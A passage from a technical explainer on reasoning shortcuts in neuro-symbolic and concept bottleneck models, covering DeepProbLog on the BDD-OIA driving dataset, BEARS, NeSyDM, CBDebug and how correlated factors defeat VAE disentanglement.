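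Under either naming scheme, the most common concept occurs about 50 times as often as the rarest. Rare concepts are hard to learn even with annotations. The 2026 model was trained on all the annotated reasons and still had an F1 of 0 on the three rarest. Its overall F1 was 71.0 for actions but only 48.7 for pairs of an action and a matching reason.

### What DeepProbLog learned

The 2023 experiment used DeepProbLog alone, because Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks don't guarantee that the predictions obey the rules. These are averages over ten runs:

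| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog + entropy penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog + concept supervision | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog + both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Extractor trained on concepts only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

For the "concepts only" row, the researchers trained the extractor on annotated concepts, froze it, and used the rule only to derive the actions. CBM-AUC, a model by Sawada and Nakamura, learns the annotated concepts along with some unnamed ones and computes the actions with a linear layer.

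Without annotations, DeepProbLog scored slightly higher than CBM-AUC on actions but almost 23 points lower on concepts. Its concept score also varied by 6.2 points between runs, while its label score varied by 0.1. We would expect this if many different sets of concepts fit the labels about equally well. Supervision raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the label score by about 3.

It's hard to tell how bad a concept F1 of 39.4 is. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* gives CBM-AUC a mean concept F1 of 34.2, while the 2023 table gives it 62.1, so the two papers probably compute the score differently. The 2023 score may average the F1 for "present" with the F1 for "absent". If so, based on the dataset's counts, a model that marked all 21 concepts absent in every frame would score about 47. DeepProbLog would then score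 below this trivial model without the entropy penalty and only just above it with the penalty.

The confusion matrices, which don't depend on that question, compare whole combinations of predicted concepts with the true ones on the training frames for each action. A model with the intended concepts would fill only the diagonal. For some actions, DeepProbLog assigned every true combination to a single predicted one, much like the unrestricted models in the parity task. This also happened with the entropy penalty. Concept supervision brought the matrices much closer to diagonal, except for left turns.

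### Why left turns stayed collapsed

Marconato and colleagues blame the annotations. In a large share of the frames where a left turn is possible, the annotators marked none of the reasons the rule requires.

About 5,900 frames in the dataset have the label "turn left". The three reasons for turning left occur 1,404 times in total under the 2020 names and 1,132 times under the 2026 names. So at least three quarters of these frames have no annotated reason to turn left, and a model that reproduced every annotation would miss all of them.

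The way Xu and colleagues defined the action probably explains the gap. BDD100K contains few opportunities to turn, so they merged turning left with changing to the left lane. An open lane is enough for a lane change, but none of the three reasons describes an open lane. Xu and colleagues also note that the explanations for turning give reasons why the action is *not* possible.

This breaks an assumption behind the theory of shortcuts, that the true concepts always lead to the right label. In the digit tasks, a model can predict the right labels from either true or wrong concepts, but for most left turns in BDD-OIA it can do so only from wrong ones, if we take the annotations as the truth. This contradiction may explain part of the drop in label accuracy caused by concept supervision.

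According to the 2023 paper, every version of DeepProbLog predicted the reasons for left turns as absent. A probabilistic predictor can do this and still predict a left turn. If it gives each of the three reasons a probability of 0.4 and gives zero probability to anything that would prevent the turn, the probability of turning left is 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78, although each reason is more likely absent than present.

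Under the 2026 names, the reasons for turning right are just as scarce, with 1,404 mentions for about 6,500 frames, so right turns should also have collapsed under supervision. The paper reports a collapse only for left turns, which remains unexplained.

### One network for 21 concepts

The main text of the 2023 paper describes all models from the even-odd experiment onward as disentangled, but the appendix contradicts this for BDD-OIA. An object detector's pre-trained layers turn the whole frame into a list of 2,048 numbers, and one fully connected network predicts all 21 concepts from that list. Nothing prevents the output for "red light" from responding to pedestrians. The experiment is therefore evidence that wrong concepts can support good labels on real images, but it can't show whether disentanglement would have prevented the wrong concepts.

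In theory it could have helped enormously. For the left-turn rule alone, 7⁷ × 57⁵⁷ maps fit the labels, because seven of the 64 combinations allow the turn and 57 don't. That is about 10¹⁰⁶. Now suppose each of the six concepts has its own map, and go through the combinations:

- A frame with one reason to turn and nothing against it has the label "turn left". All three detectors for reasons against turning must therefore stay off when their object is absent.
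- A frame with none of the six concepts doesn't allow the turn. Since the detectors for reasons against are off, the detectors for reasons in favour must be off as well.
- Each reason in favour, on its own, must then switch on its own detector, or the model would miss the turn.
- Adding a reason against to one of these frames cancels the turn, so its detector has to come on.

Only the identity is left, and seven of the 64 combinations are enough to prove it. But one of the seven is a frame where a front car turning left is the only reason to turn. Without such a frame, the detector for that concept can always stay off, as the pedestrian detector could when the camera never recorded a pedestrian without a red light. Under the 2026 names, this concept occurs only 150 times across all combinations.

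Such an extractor is hard to build for driving scenes. In the digit and shape tasks, the researchers could pass each object through the same network. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) state in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* that this option is not available for BDD-OIA. Some concepts, such as a clear road or a missing lane, have no object to cut out. Others depend on where an object is. A parked car and a car blocking the lane may look the same in a cut-out, but only the second is a reason to stop. Xu and colleagues' model therefore combines features of detected objects with features of the whole scene.

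Ling and colleagues gave each action its own module for selecting the relevant regions, since stopping depends more on the road ahead and turning more on the sides. This separates the actions, but several concepts still share each module.

Prototypes didn't solve the problem either, and they helped much less here than on Kand-Logic. This is probably because a frame with a dozen vehicles and eight pedestrians contains many concepts at once, so it doesn't belong to a single cluster.

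### Doubt that an independent model cannot express

If the data can't determine the concepts, a model could at least represent that uncertainty, so that an engineer would know which concepts to distrust. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that most current predictors usually can't represent it, because they treat the concepts as independent of one another given the input.

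Their example is two-digit XOR, which is two-bit parity with images of zeros and ones. If both digits share an extractor, the only shortcut is again to swap 0 and 1 throughout. For a picture of a 1 followed by a 0, the labels are consistent with both (1,0) and (0,1), so a model that reflects this ambiguity would give each a probability of 0.5.

An independent model has only two numbers to set, the probability a that the first digit is a 1 and the probability b that the second is. To be undecided about each digit it must set both to 0.5, and then every combination gets 0.5 × 0.5:

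| Combination | Suitable doubt | Independent model | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Half the probability is now on combinations with the wrong label. In general, the correct label gets

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

which equals 1 only if one of the two numbers is 1 and the other is 0. Training for accurate labels therefore pushes the model to be certain, either of the truth or of the swap. In the experiment, all 20 runs learned the labels, and 11 of them learned the swap.

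Under the general theorem, an independent model can spread its probability over exactly the combinations that the fitting maps assign to a given input only if those combinations result from fixing some concepts and letting the rest take every possible value. For example, a driving model that is certain of a red light can be unsure whether there is also a pedestrian, since the car stops either way. But it can't be unsure which of the two it has detected, because a probability of 0.5 on each would give a probability of 0.25 to neither being there, and so to driving on.

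Not everyone accepts that independence is a problem. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) found that an independent model learned the right concepts where a more expressive one failed. Their task also uses images of zeros and ones, but the label is 0 only if both digits are 1. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcut, because the label 0 identifies the ones and the zeros then follow. They compared several models on both tasks. The calibration error in the table below measures misplaced confidence. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

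calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in group) × |accuracy − confidence|

A model that is 90 per cent confident and right half the time has an error of 40 points.

| Model and training objective | Concept accuracy, task without shortcut | Calibration error, XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual | 99.9 | 55.0 |
| Joint, usual | 69.3 | 45.0 |
| Joint, equal spread | 75.7 | 6.6 |
| One digit after the other, usual | 99.9 | 55.0 |
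| One digit after the other, equal spread | 88.8 | 10.2 |

All five had label accuracy above 99 per cent on both tasks. The joint model has a separate output for each of the four combinations. The "equal spread" objective trains a model to divide its probability evenly among all combinations that fit the label. This works for XOR, where the data cannot settle which of the two combinations is correct. In the other task, three combinations share the label 1, and the objective rewards the model for staying uncertain even where the data could resolve the doubt.

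Assuming that concepts are independent prevents a model from representing the right kind of uncertainty about them when there are shortcuts. Dropping the assumption isn't enough to produce that uncertainty, and the objective that does produce it reduces accuracy when there are no shortcuts. A programmer can also make the concepts depend on each other by adding hidden variables to a DeepProbLog program, although benchmarks normally fix the program in advance.

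Driving scenes give another reason to want dependence between concepts. If a van hides part of the road, the image doesn't determine the true concepts, and a correct model may have to assign probability to several combinations of concepts even if the rule allows no shortcuts.

### Ensembles and diffusion models

BEARS represents dependence between concepts by averaging several models that each treat the concepts as independent. Suppose one extractor labels every pedestrian and every red light as a red light, and another labels both as pedestrians. Each gives its label a probability of 1 and correctly predicts "stop". Their average gives each concept a probability of 0.5 and an empty road a probability of zero, because BEARS averages the probabilities of whole combinations of concepts.

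Training adds one extractor at a time. Extractor number t maximises

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(C | x) ‖ average of extractors 1 to t) + γ₂ · H(p_t(C | x))

The first term rewards correct labels. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rewards finding a different shortcut by measuring how far the new extractor's concepts differ from the ensemble's average. The third rewards uncertainty within the extractor itself. The two weights γ set the balance between the terms. In theory, covering every shortcut could take as many extractors as there are maps that fit. In the experiments, five to ten extractors improved calibration considerably, though training time grows in proportion to their number.

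Marconato and colleagues started with a DeepProbLog model that had a label F1 of 72 and a concept F1 of 34 on BDD-OIA. The table shows the model's concept calibration error, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect of three remedies.

| Method | All concepts | Forward and stop | Right turn | Left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 84 | 75 | 79 | 59 |
| Ordinary deep ensemble | 79 | 62 | 71 | 37 |
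| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 68 | 26 | 26 | 11 |
| BEARS | 58 | 14 | 10 | 2 |

DeepProbLog had high confidence in almost all of its concept predictions, and most of them were wrong. Like BEARS, an ordinary ensemble averages several networks, but the term that makes its networks differ ignores the rule, and the ensemble helped little. The probabilistic bottleneck, which predicts a distribution for each concept instead of a single value, came closest to BEARS.

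The first column is higher than the other three in every row, so it can't be their average. It may measure confidence in the full combination of 21 concepts, which is much harder to get right. If so, BEARS is well calibrated within each group of concepts but still far too confident about the scene as a whole.

A low calibration error doesn't mean the concepts are useful, either. A model that predicted each concept's average frequency for every image would be perfectly calibrated. This matters most for left turns, where an error of 2 could partly reflect low probabilities for concepts that the annotators rarely marked.

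A better test of the uncertainty estimates is whether they help someone improve the model. On a version of the Kandinsky task, the researchers began with ten labelled red squares, then asked for labels on the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90 per cent after 50 requests. With DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, it levelled off at around 75 per cent, the same as when objects were chosen at random. The researchers did not run this test on driving scenes, where an annotator would have to judge lanes and right of way instead of naming a colour.

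NeSyDM, a neuro-symbolic predictor that van Krieken and colleagues also introduced in 2025, uses a discrete diffusion model as its extractor. It starts with the concepts hidden and fills them in over several steps, taking into account those already filled in. In the XOR example, it could choose the first digit at random and then make the second differ, which gives (0,1) and (1,0) a probability of 0.5 each. Van Krieken and colleagues report significant improvements over independent models on rsbench. Unlike BEARS, NeSyDM needs only one extractor, but it has to run it several times for each image.

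## Concept bottleneck models: when the rule is learned as well

Almost all the models so far received the correct rule in advance, but a concept bottleneck model, a design Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, has to learn it. A second, simple layer learns from the labels how to turn the extractor's concepts into a prediction. This layer is usually linear, so each concept has a weight that a person can read. A radiologist can see that "lesion present" made "malignant" more likely, and can correct the concept by hand if the model missed the lesion.

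Learning the rule is useful when nobody can write it down, as with recognising a bird species. But the labels then have to determine two things at once. With β* for the true rule and β for the learned one, a model fits the labels when

β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support

With a fixed rule, only α can be wrong. When the rule β is learned as well, an error in β can cancel an error in α. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of reasoning shortcuts to this case. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that the problem also affects neuro-symbolic predictors that learn their rules from data.

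### Correct up to renaming

If nobody annotates the concepts, the model's outputs have no names. The first might detect red lights and the second pedestrians, or the first might be on whenever there is no red light. It would be unreasonable to call these errors, so Bortolotti and colleagues use a looser standard than the identity. A model has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

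Here P reorders the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept separately and reversibly. The learned rule must undo both changes and then apply the true rule for every combination c, including those absent from the training data. Any other pair (α, β) that fits the labels as well as possible is a joint reasoning shortcut.

The condition on α is a form of disentanglement. The concepts can be in any order, but the condition excludes detectors that are always on or always off, which the earlier definition allowed.

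### What renaming can repair

The example of the car that stops for a pedestrian or a red light shows the difference. In the table below, each column is a concept map, and the last row gives the one reported combination for which the learned rule outputs "go".

| Pedestrian, red light | Label | Reordered and flipped | Mixed | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | go | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | stop | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
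| 1, 0 | stop | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | stop | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **"Go" only for** | | **1, 0** | **0, 0** | **1, 1** |

All three models predict every label correctly. In the "reordered and flipped" column, the first output means "no red light" and the second means "pedestrian". An engineer with a few annotated frames can find this out, rename the outputs and rewrite the rule to match. This model has the intended semantics.

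In the "mixed" column, the first output detects pedestrians, but the second is on when either a pedestrian or a red light is present, but not both. Renaming the second output doesn't make it a red-light detector. The four combinations of outputs are still distinct, so a table that lists the objects present for each combination could recover the true concepts. With the 21 concepts of the driving dataset, such a table could need about two million entries.

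The "merged" map assigns the same values to all three "stop" combinations, so no renaming can separate them. With the true rule, this map would get all four labels wrong. It fits only because the learned rule's errors cancel the map's.

The same test applies to models with a fixed rule. The full swap of even and odd digits on MNIST-EvenOdd gives every digit its own name, so ten annotated digits would be enough to repair it after training. The map that uses three names for ten digits can't be repaired this way, because it gives different digits the same name.

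### Counting pairs instead of maps

With the true rule fixed, the car had 26 shortcuts. To count the joint ones, suppose the learned rule outputs "stop" for k of the four reported combinations. Each of the three true "stop" combinations can then go to any of these k, and the "go" combination to any of the other 4 − k. Adding up over all possible rules gives

Σ C(4, k) × k³ × (4 − k) = 12 + 96 + 108 = 216

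pairs that fit. Eight of them have the intended semantics (two orders, times two ways of naming each concept's values), which leaves 208 joint shortcuts.

Disentanglement removes all 208 if every combination occurs. If the pedestrian detector always gave the same output, the rule would receive the same input for a lone pedestrian as for an empty road, and no rule can give the same input two labels. So each detector must respond to its own object, and only the names remain undetermined.

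Without the frames that show a pedestrian and no red light, a disentangled extractor allows 20 shortcuts when the rule is learned, compared with one when the rule is fixed. In 16 of the 20, the pedestrian detector is constant. In the other four, both detectors are correct up to renaming, but the rule wrongly outputs "go" for the combination missing from the data. Neither renaming the concepts nor annotating more of the same frames can fix that error.

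Bortolotti and colleagues counted shortcuts for MNIST-SumParity, where the label is whether the sum of two digits is odd. With only the digits 0, 1 and 2, the counts are:

| | True rule fixed | Rule learned |
|---|---|---|
| One extractor for the whole pair | 799,999 | about 274 million |
| Each digit processed separately | 11 | 384 |

The top row follows from the same kind of sum as for the car. The bottom row comes from Bortolotti and colleagues, whose count assumes the model can swap the two digits. They write that the counts "grow proportionally" without separate processing, which greatly understates the difference.

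With four digits, the bottom row becomes 63 and about 111,000. Much of this growth comes from counting rules that differ only in entries the model never uses. For example, a model that uses two names for three digits leaves five of the nine entries in its rule unused, and each way of filling them counts as a separate shortcut. If such rules are counted as one, 384 falls to 12. Even by this stricter count, the gap between learned and fixed rules widens with more digits. With eight, there are about 4.2 million joint shortcuts, compared with 262,000 for a fixed rule.

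### When the labels are enough

The identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues says when a model must have the intended semantics. Besides a list of concepts that matches the real one, it requires that:

- the input always determines the true concepts, and the true concepts always determine the label;
- the task has no joint shortcut among deterministic maps and rules;
- the model gets less confidence in a label from splitting its probability between two concept combinations with different labels than from choosing the better one;
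- training reaches the best possible fit.

The condition on confidence is similar to the one for fixed rules. The paper proves that this condition holds for most of the bottleneck models in its experiments, though it doesn't hold for every bottleneck model.

Digit addition has no joint shortcuts if training covers all 100 digit pairs and a shared extractor processes the digits separately. If the extractor gave 3 and 4 the same label, the rule would have to produce both 3 + 0 = 3 and 4 + 0 = 4 from the same input. Each of the ten digits therefore needs its own label, and the training pairs then determine the whole addition table. There are 10! ways to assign the labels, and relabeling can recover the correct digits from any of them.

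### Ten digits become two

The experiments compared six kinds of model, each trained from five random starting points. DeepProbLog received the true rule. The others learned theirs:

- a concept bottleneck model without concept annotations, whose second layer had a weight for each pair of digits;
- Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns a truth table and applies it with fuzzy logic;
- a version of Deep Symbolic Learning with probabilities in place of fuzzy logic;
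- an ensemble based on BEARS, with one learned rule and several extractors;
- a self-explaining neural network, which scores its own concepts for each input and also has to reconstruct the image.

Before scoring the concepts, Bortolotti and colleagues matched the learned concepts to the true ones with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. A harmless change of names therefore doesn't explain a low score. To score a learned rule, they gave it the true concepts, renamed according to the same matching, and compared its answers with the correct labels. The table gives F1 scores for the labels, the concepts and the rule.

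| Model | Digit addition | Parity of the sum | Collapse, parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, true rule given | 98 / 99 / – | 99 / 43 / – | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck | 98 / 99 / 100 | 90 / 9 / 54 | 0.66 |
| Self-explaining network | 97 / 80 / 75 | 99 / 49 / 53 | 0.01 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 96 / 98 / 100 | 94 / 7 / 52 | 0.80 |
| Same, with probabilities | 91 / 92 / 90 | 99 / 7 / 50 | 0.80 |
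| BEARS-based ensemble | 76 / 87 / 67 | 99 / 30 / 36 | 0.22 |

On addition, most models recovered both the digits and the rule. The bottleneck model needed a small entropy penalty to do so. Without it, the label score stayed at 98, but the concept score fell from 99 to 74 and the rule score from 100 to 37.

On parity, a collapse of 0.80 means that the two Deep Symbolic Learning models used two of the ten names. Their concept score of 7 is what a perfect detector of odd and even digits would get. Each of the detector's two names would cover five digits, but the matching can pair each name with only one digit. The two matched digits would each have a precision of 1/5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 33. The other eight digits would have an F1 of 0, so the average over all ten would be 6.7, which rounds to 7.

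Their rule scores near 50 are also less bad than they look. A rule that receives only two names uses four of its 100 entries. Training never sets the other 96, so the rule's outputs on real digits are only guesses.

The parity of a sum depends only on the parity of each digit, so one could argue that these models are not mistaken. Bortolotti and colleagues accept that several vocabularies may suit one task, and that a coarser one may have fewer shortcuts. If the concepts were "odd" and "even" from the start, this task would have no joint shortcuts with a shared extractor. The collapse does harm when someone expects the concepts to be digits, for example to reuse the extractor for addition.

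Concept scores were low on two other datasets as well. One was a version of Clevr, which consists of rendered three-dimensional scenes, here with two to four objects each and three classes defined by rules such as "a large cube and a large cylinder". All three models tested scored 99 on labels but only 19 to 25 on concepts. The rules include only two of the eight colours, blue and yellow, so a model can't learn to distinguish the other six from the labels. The learned rules had an F1 of 1 out of 100 on randomly chosen combinations. Guessing among the three classes would score higher, so the matching of concepts may partly explain the low score.

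On BDD-OIA, the bottleneck model scored 62 on labels, 43 on concepts and 42 on its rule. DeepProbLog, which was given the true rule, scored 69 on labels and 44 on concepts. Having the true rule made almost no difference to the concept score, although the dataset's contradictory annotations make both scores hard to interpret.

### Remedies that prevent merging

Bortolotti and colleagues tried several remedies for the bottleneck model on the parity task. They annotated two more digits at a time, and also trained the rule directly on true digits and their labels. Without annotations, they used reconstruction, an entropy penalty and contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a network to assign similar concepts to altered copies of one picture and different concepts to different pictures.

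Concept annotations improved every score. None of the other remedies improved the concepts or the rule, even in combination. Contrastive learning did reduce collapse.

Surprisingly, preventing collapse isn't enough to ensure the right concepts, because a network can use all ten names without giving each digit its own. If each digit had its own name, the only remaining error would be which name goes with which digit, and the complete training set would determine the rule. But the network might instead divide the even digits into five groups by slant or thickness, with some twos and some fours in the same group. It would still predict parity correctly and satisfy the entropy penalty. The self-explaining network may have done something like this, since it had almost no collapse but a concept score of only 49.

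Other constraints may work better. In concurrent work cited by Bortolotti and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues prove that a bottleneck model variant with a sparsity penalty can recover the intended concepts from labels.

### Even before odd

In another version of the parity task, the training pairs include every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then encode even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, and subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct label for all the training pairs, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

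The bottleneck model's results, again as F1, depended on which annotations it received:

| Annotations | Labels, seen pairs | Labels, unseen pairs | Rule, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 | 47 |
| Rule only | 99 | 1 | 58 |
| Concepts only | 97 | 40 | 31 |
| Both | 97 | 97 | 69 |

Every unseen pair has an odd sum, so a score of 1 means the model classified nearly all of them as even. That fits the subtraction shortcut, because −1 is on the even side of any threshold between 0 and 1.

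Annotating the rule alone didn't help, because the extractor still passed the rule something other than digits. Annotating every digit raised the score only to 40. This is the second kind of error in the car example, in which the concepts are right but the rule was never trained on the missing combination. Annotating both raised the score to 97, as one would expect if the rule annotations included pairs with the even digit first.

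The rule score of 69 is harder to explain, because a model with correct digits and correct labels should also have a correct rule. The score varied by 27 points between runs. Some of the learned rules may have relied on the exact probabilities from the extractor and failed when they received definite digits instead.

### When annotated concepts occur together

Annotations have a further limit when concepts are correlated. Suppose a camera's frames are annotated for pedestrians and zebra crossings, and the two nearly always occur together:

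| | No pedestrian | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| **No crossing** | 45% | 5% |
| **Crossing** | 5% | 45% |

A "pedestrian" predictor that detects only the stripes on the road is right in 90 per cent of frames. Stripes are large and always look alike, so a network may well learn to detect them before it learns to detect people.

Even an ideal predictor would use the crossing. If a figure is so blurred that its pixels fit a person and a signpost equally well, a crossing in the frame makes a pedestrian 90 per cent likely, which is the correct estimate for this camera. On a road where only one crossing in ten has a pedestrian on it, the correct estimate for the same blur would be 10 per cent, but the model would still estimate 90 per cent.

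If stripes and pedestrians always occurred together, their annotations would be identical, and a stripe detector would fit the pedestrian annotations perfectly. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that the learned rule can likewise use either of two strongly correlated concepts, regardless of which one the true rule uses.

Leakage is researchers' term for unintended information in a learned concept. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) proposed separate scores for leakage between concepts and for leakage between the concepts and the task. They found that both scores strongly predict how a model behaves.

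Leakage also makes manual corrections less effective. If an expert changes "crossing" from present to absent, the "pedestrian" value stays the same, because its predictor relied on the stripes in the image rather than the corrected concept.

### CBDebug: removing a concept and retraining

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) addresses a related problem, which is that correcting a concept fixes one prediction, but the same error returns with the next image. Their method, CBDebug, changes the model instead. They tested it on models that find or select their concepts without annotated images, so the results aren't direct evidence about models with annotated concepts. They argue that those models have the same shortcuts, but that the shortcuts are harder to see.

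First, an expert reviews the learned concepts and removes those that shouldn't affect the label, such as "beach" in a model that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Removal alone may not be enough, because other concepts can carry the same information. The model may also have underused other useful concepts because it relied on the one that was removed.

Retraining has three steps. CBDebug records how strongly each training image activates the removed concepts. It then shuffles the labels, which breaks any link between background and bird, and trains a classifier to distinguish the shuffled data from the original. If η is the classifier's probability that an image's background and label come from the shuffled data, the image gets the weight

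u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 90 per cent of each kind appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on water then make up 45 per cent of the original data and 25 per cent of the shuffled data, so their weight is 25/45, or about 0.56. Waterbirds on land rise from 5 to 25 per cent, so their weight is 5. After weighting, all four combinations of bird and background have the same total weight.

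Weights can correct for a rare combination but not for a missing one, which has no images to weight. Even when a combination is only rare, a few images with very large weights can make training unstable. In its third step, CBDebug therefore alters images with low weights, for example by pasting a patch of bamboo onto a waterbird on water, and keeps the label.

Six computer science graduate students did the removal for two models. PIP-Net bases its predictions on typical image patches. Post-hoc CBM uses text concepts such as "hooked seabird beak", which it scores with CLIP. Besides the birds, the students worked on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and indoor and outdoor scenes mislead the model. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of class and background.

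| Method | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, pets | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Removal only | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights only | 74.2 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 87.3 |
| Altered images only | 75.5 | 55.6 | 25.9 | 86.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

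Removal alone hurt Post-hoc CBM, which started with only 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net had 100 to 200. Ordinary retraining on the same biased images brought new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo", into the model's top five. After CBDebug, the top five concepts for both kinds of bird were all features of the bird.

Weighting explains most of Post-hoc CBM's improvement on birds, where it did slightly better without the altered images than with them. But both results varied by more than 15 points between sessions, so the difference means little. The students also agreed on only about half of the text concepts to remove, compared with 98 per cent of PIP-Net's bird patches.

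Enouen and Galhotra then replaced the students with a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo. On CelebA, a set of portraits where a person's sex misleads a model that predicts hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent. Weighting alone again did slightly better for the worst group, at 53.3 per cent.

These scores measure how well the model predicts labels, not whether the remaining concepts match their names. In Post-hoc CBM, CBDebug changed only the last layer and left the extractor frozen, so if the "hooked seabird beak" concept responded to water beforehand, it still did afterwards.

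## Correlated factors: when the training data prevent disentanglement

In the digit tasks, researchers built disentanglement into the extractor. The correct digits always fitted the training labels, but wrong digits could fit them equally well. Correlated factors can cause trouble earlier, when a model has to learn which factors an image contains. A model that separates the factors correctly may then fit the training data worse than one that mixes them, even if every combination of factor values occurs.

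Most disentanglement methods try to give each factor its own latent, or internal variable, by making the latents statistically independent, and this requirement causes the problem when the factors are correlated in the training data.

### How a variational autoencoder learns

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns from images without labels. An encoder network turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z | x) over a short list of latents z. A decoder network then tries to redraw the image from values sampled from that distribution. Training maximises

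E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation rewards accurate reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior p(z), a fixed distribution in which the latents are usually independent. The VAE creates a new image by sampling latents from the prior and decoding them. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log probability that the model assigns to the training images, so a well-fitted VAE generates each kind of image about as often as it occurs in the data.

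This objective can't identify the factors on its own. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that even when the true factors are independent, a model whose latents mix the factors can fit the data exactly as well as a disentangled model. The digit tasks have the same kind of tie.

### Why the disentangled model loses

With correlated factors there is no longer a tie. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use body height and foot length as their example. Suppose a collection of photographs has these invented frequencies:

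| | Short | Tall |
|---|---|---|
| **Small feet** | 45% | 5% |
| **Large feet** | 5% | 45% |

A disentangled VAE has one latent for height and one for feet. Since the prior makes them independent, the best the model can do is generate each of the four combinations 25 per cent of the time. It produces tall people with small feet five times too often. The average cost in log probability per image is

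0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

This is also the mutual information between height and foot length, the amount that one factor reveals about the other.

Consider a model whose first latent records height and whose second records whether the feet match the height, meaning small feet on a short person or large feet on a tall one. Half the people are tall, and 90 per cent have matching feet whether they are tall or short. The two latents are therefore independent, and the model can exactly reproduce the frequencies of all four combinations of height and foot length. But neither latent represents foot length. The car with a learned rule could mix its concepts in the same way, but there the mixed concepts fit the data only as well as the true ones. Here they fit better, by 0.53 bits per image.

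Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper applies to continuous factors. Suppose the true factors are dependent, the prior treats the latents as independent, and some smooth, invertible map turns the distribution of the factors into the prior. Then no disentangled model can match the data distribution, but some entangled model does.

The proof is short. If each latent depends on only one factor, independent latents can generate only independent factors. The real factors are dependent, so the generated distribution p_θ(c) differs from the true one, p*(c). The expected log likelihood then falls short of the optimum by

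KL(p*(c) ‖ p_θ(c))

which is greater than zero whenever the two distributions differ. (This formula assumes that each image determines its factors, as the rendered images in the experiments mostly do.)

More photographs with the same frequencies would not help, because the penalty is already an average over unlimited data. A prior that could learn the correlation would remove the penalty but only bring back the tie.

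### 4,260 models on correlated images

A theorem about the best possible fit doesn't establish what trained networks do, and methods for disentanglement add their own penalties to the VAE objective. Träuble and colleagues therefore trained 2,880 models without labels and another 1,380 with a form of weak supervision. The unsupervised models covered six methods: β-VAE, FactorVAE, AnnealedVAE, β-TC-VAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. Each method had six settings, with five random starting points per setting, for a total of 180 models per training set.

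The images came from three standard collections: Shapes3D (an object in a coloured room), dSprites (flat shapes) and MPI3D (a robot arm). In each training set the researchers correlated one pair of factors and sampled the others uniformly. With both factors scaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²)

A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. At σ = 0.7, the most mismatched combination is 36 per cent as common as a perfectly matched one. At 0.4 this falls to 4 per cent, and at 0.2 the ratio is about 1 to 270,000, which Träuble and colleagues treat as zero.

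To measure entanglement, they trained a classifier to predict the factors from the latents and recorded how important each latent was for each factor. The entanglement score for two factors is the highest importance threshold at which some latent still counts as important for both, so a high score means that the factors share a latent. The table gives averages over 180 models, with the median for the uncorrelated pairs in the last column.

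| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Shapes3D, colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D, colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.09–0.10 |
| dSprites, orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two arm movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

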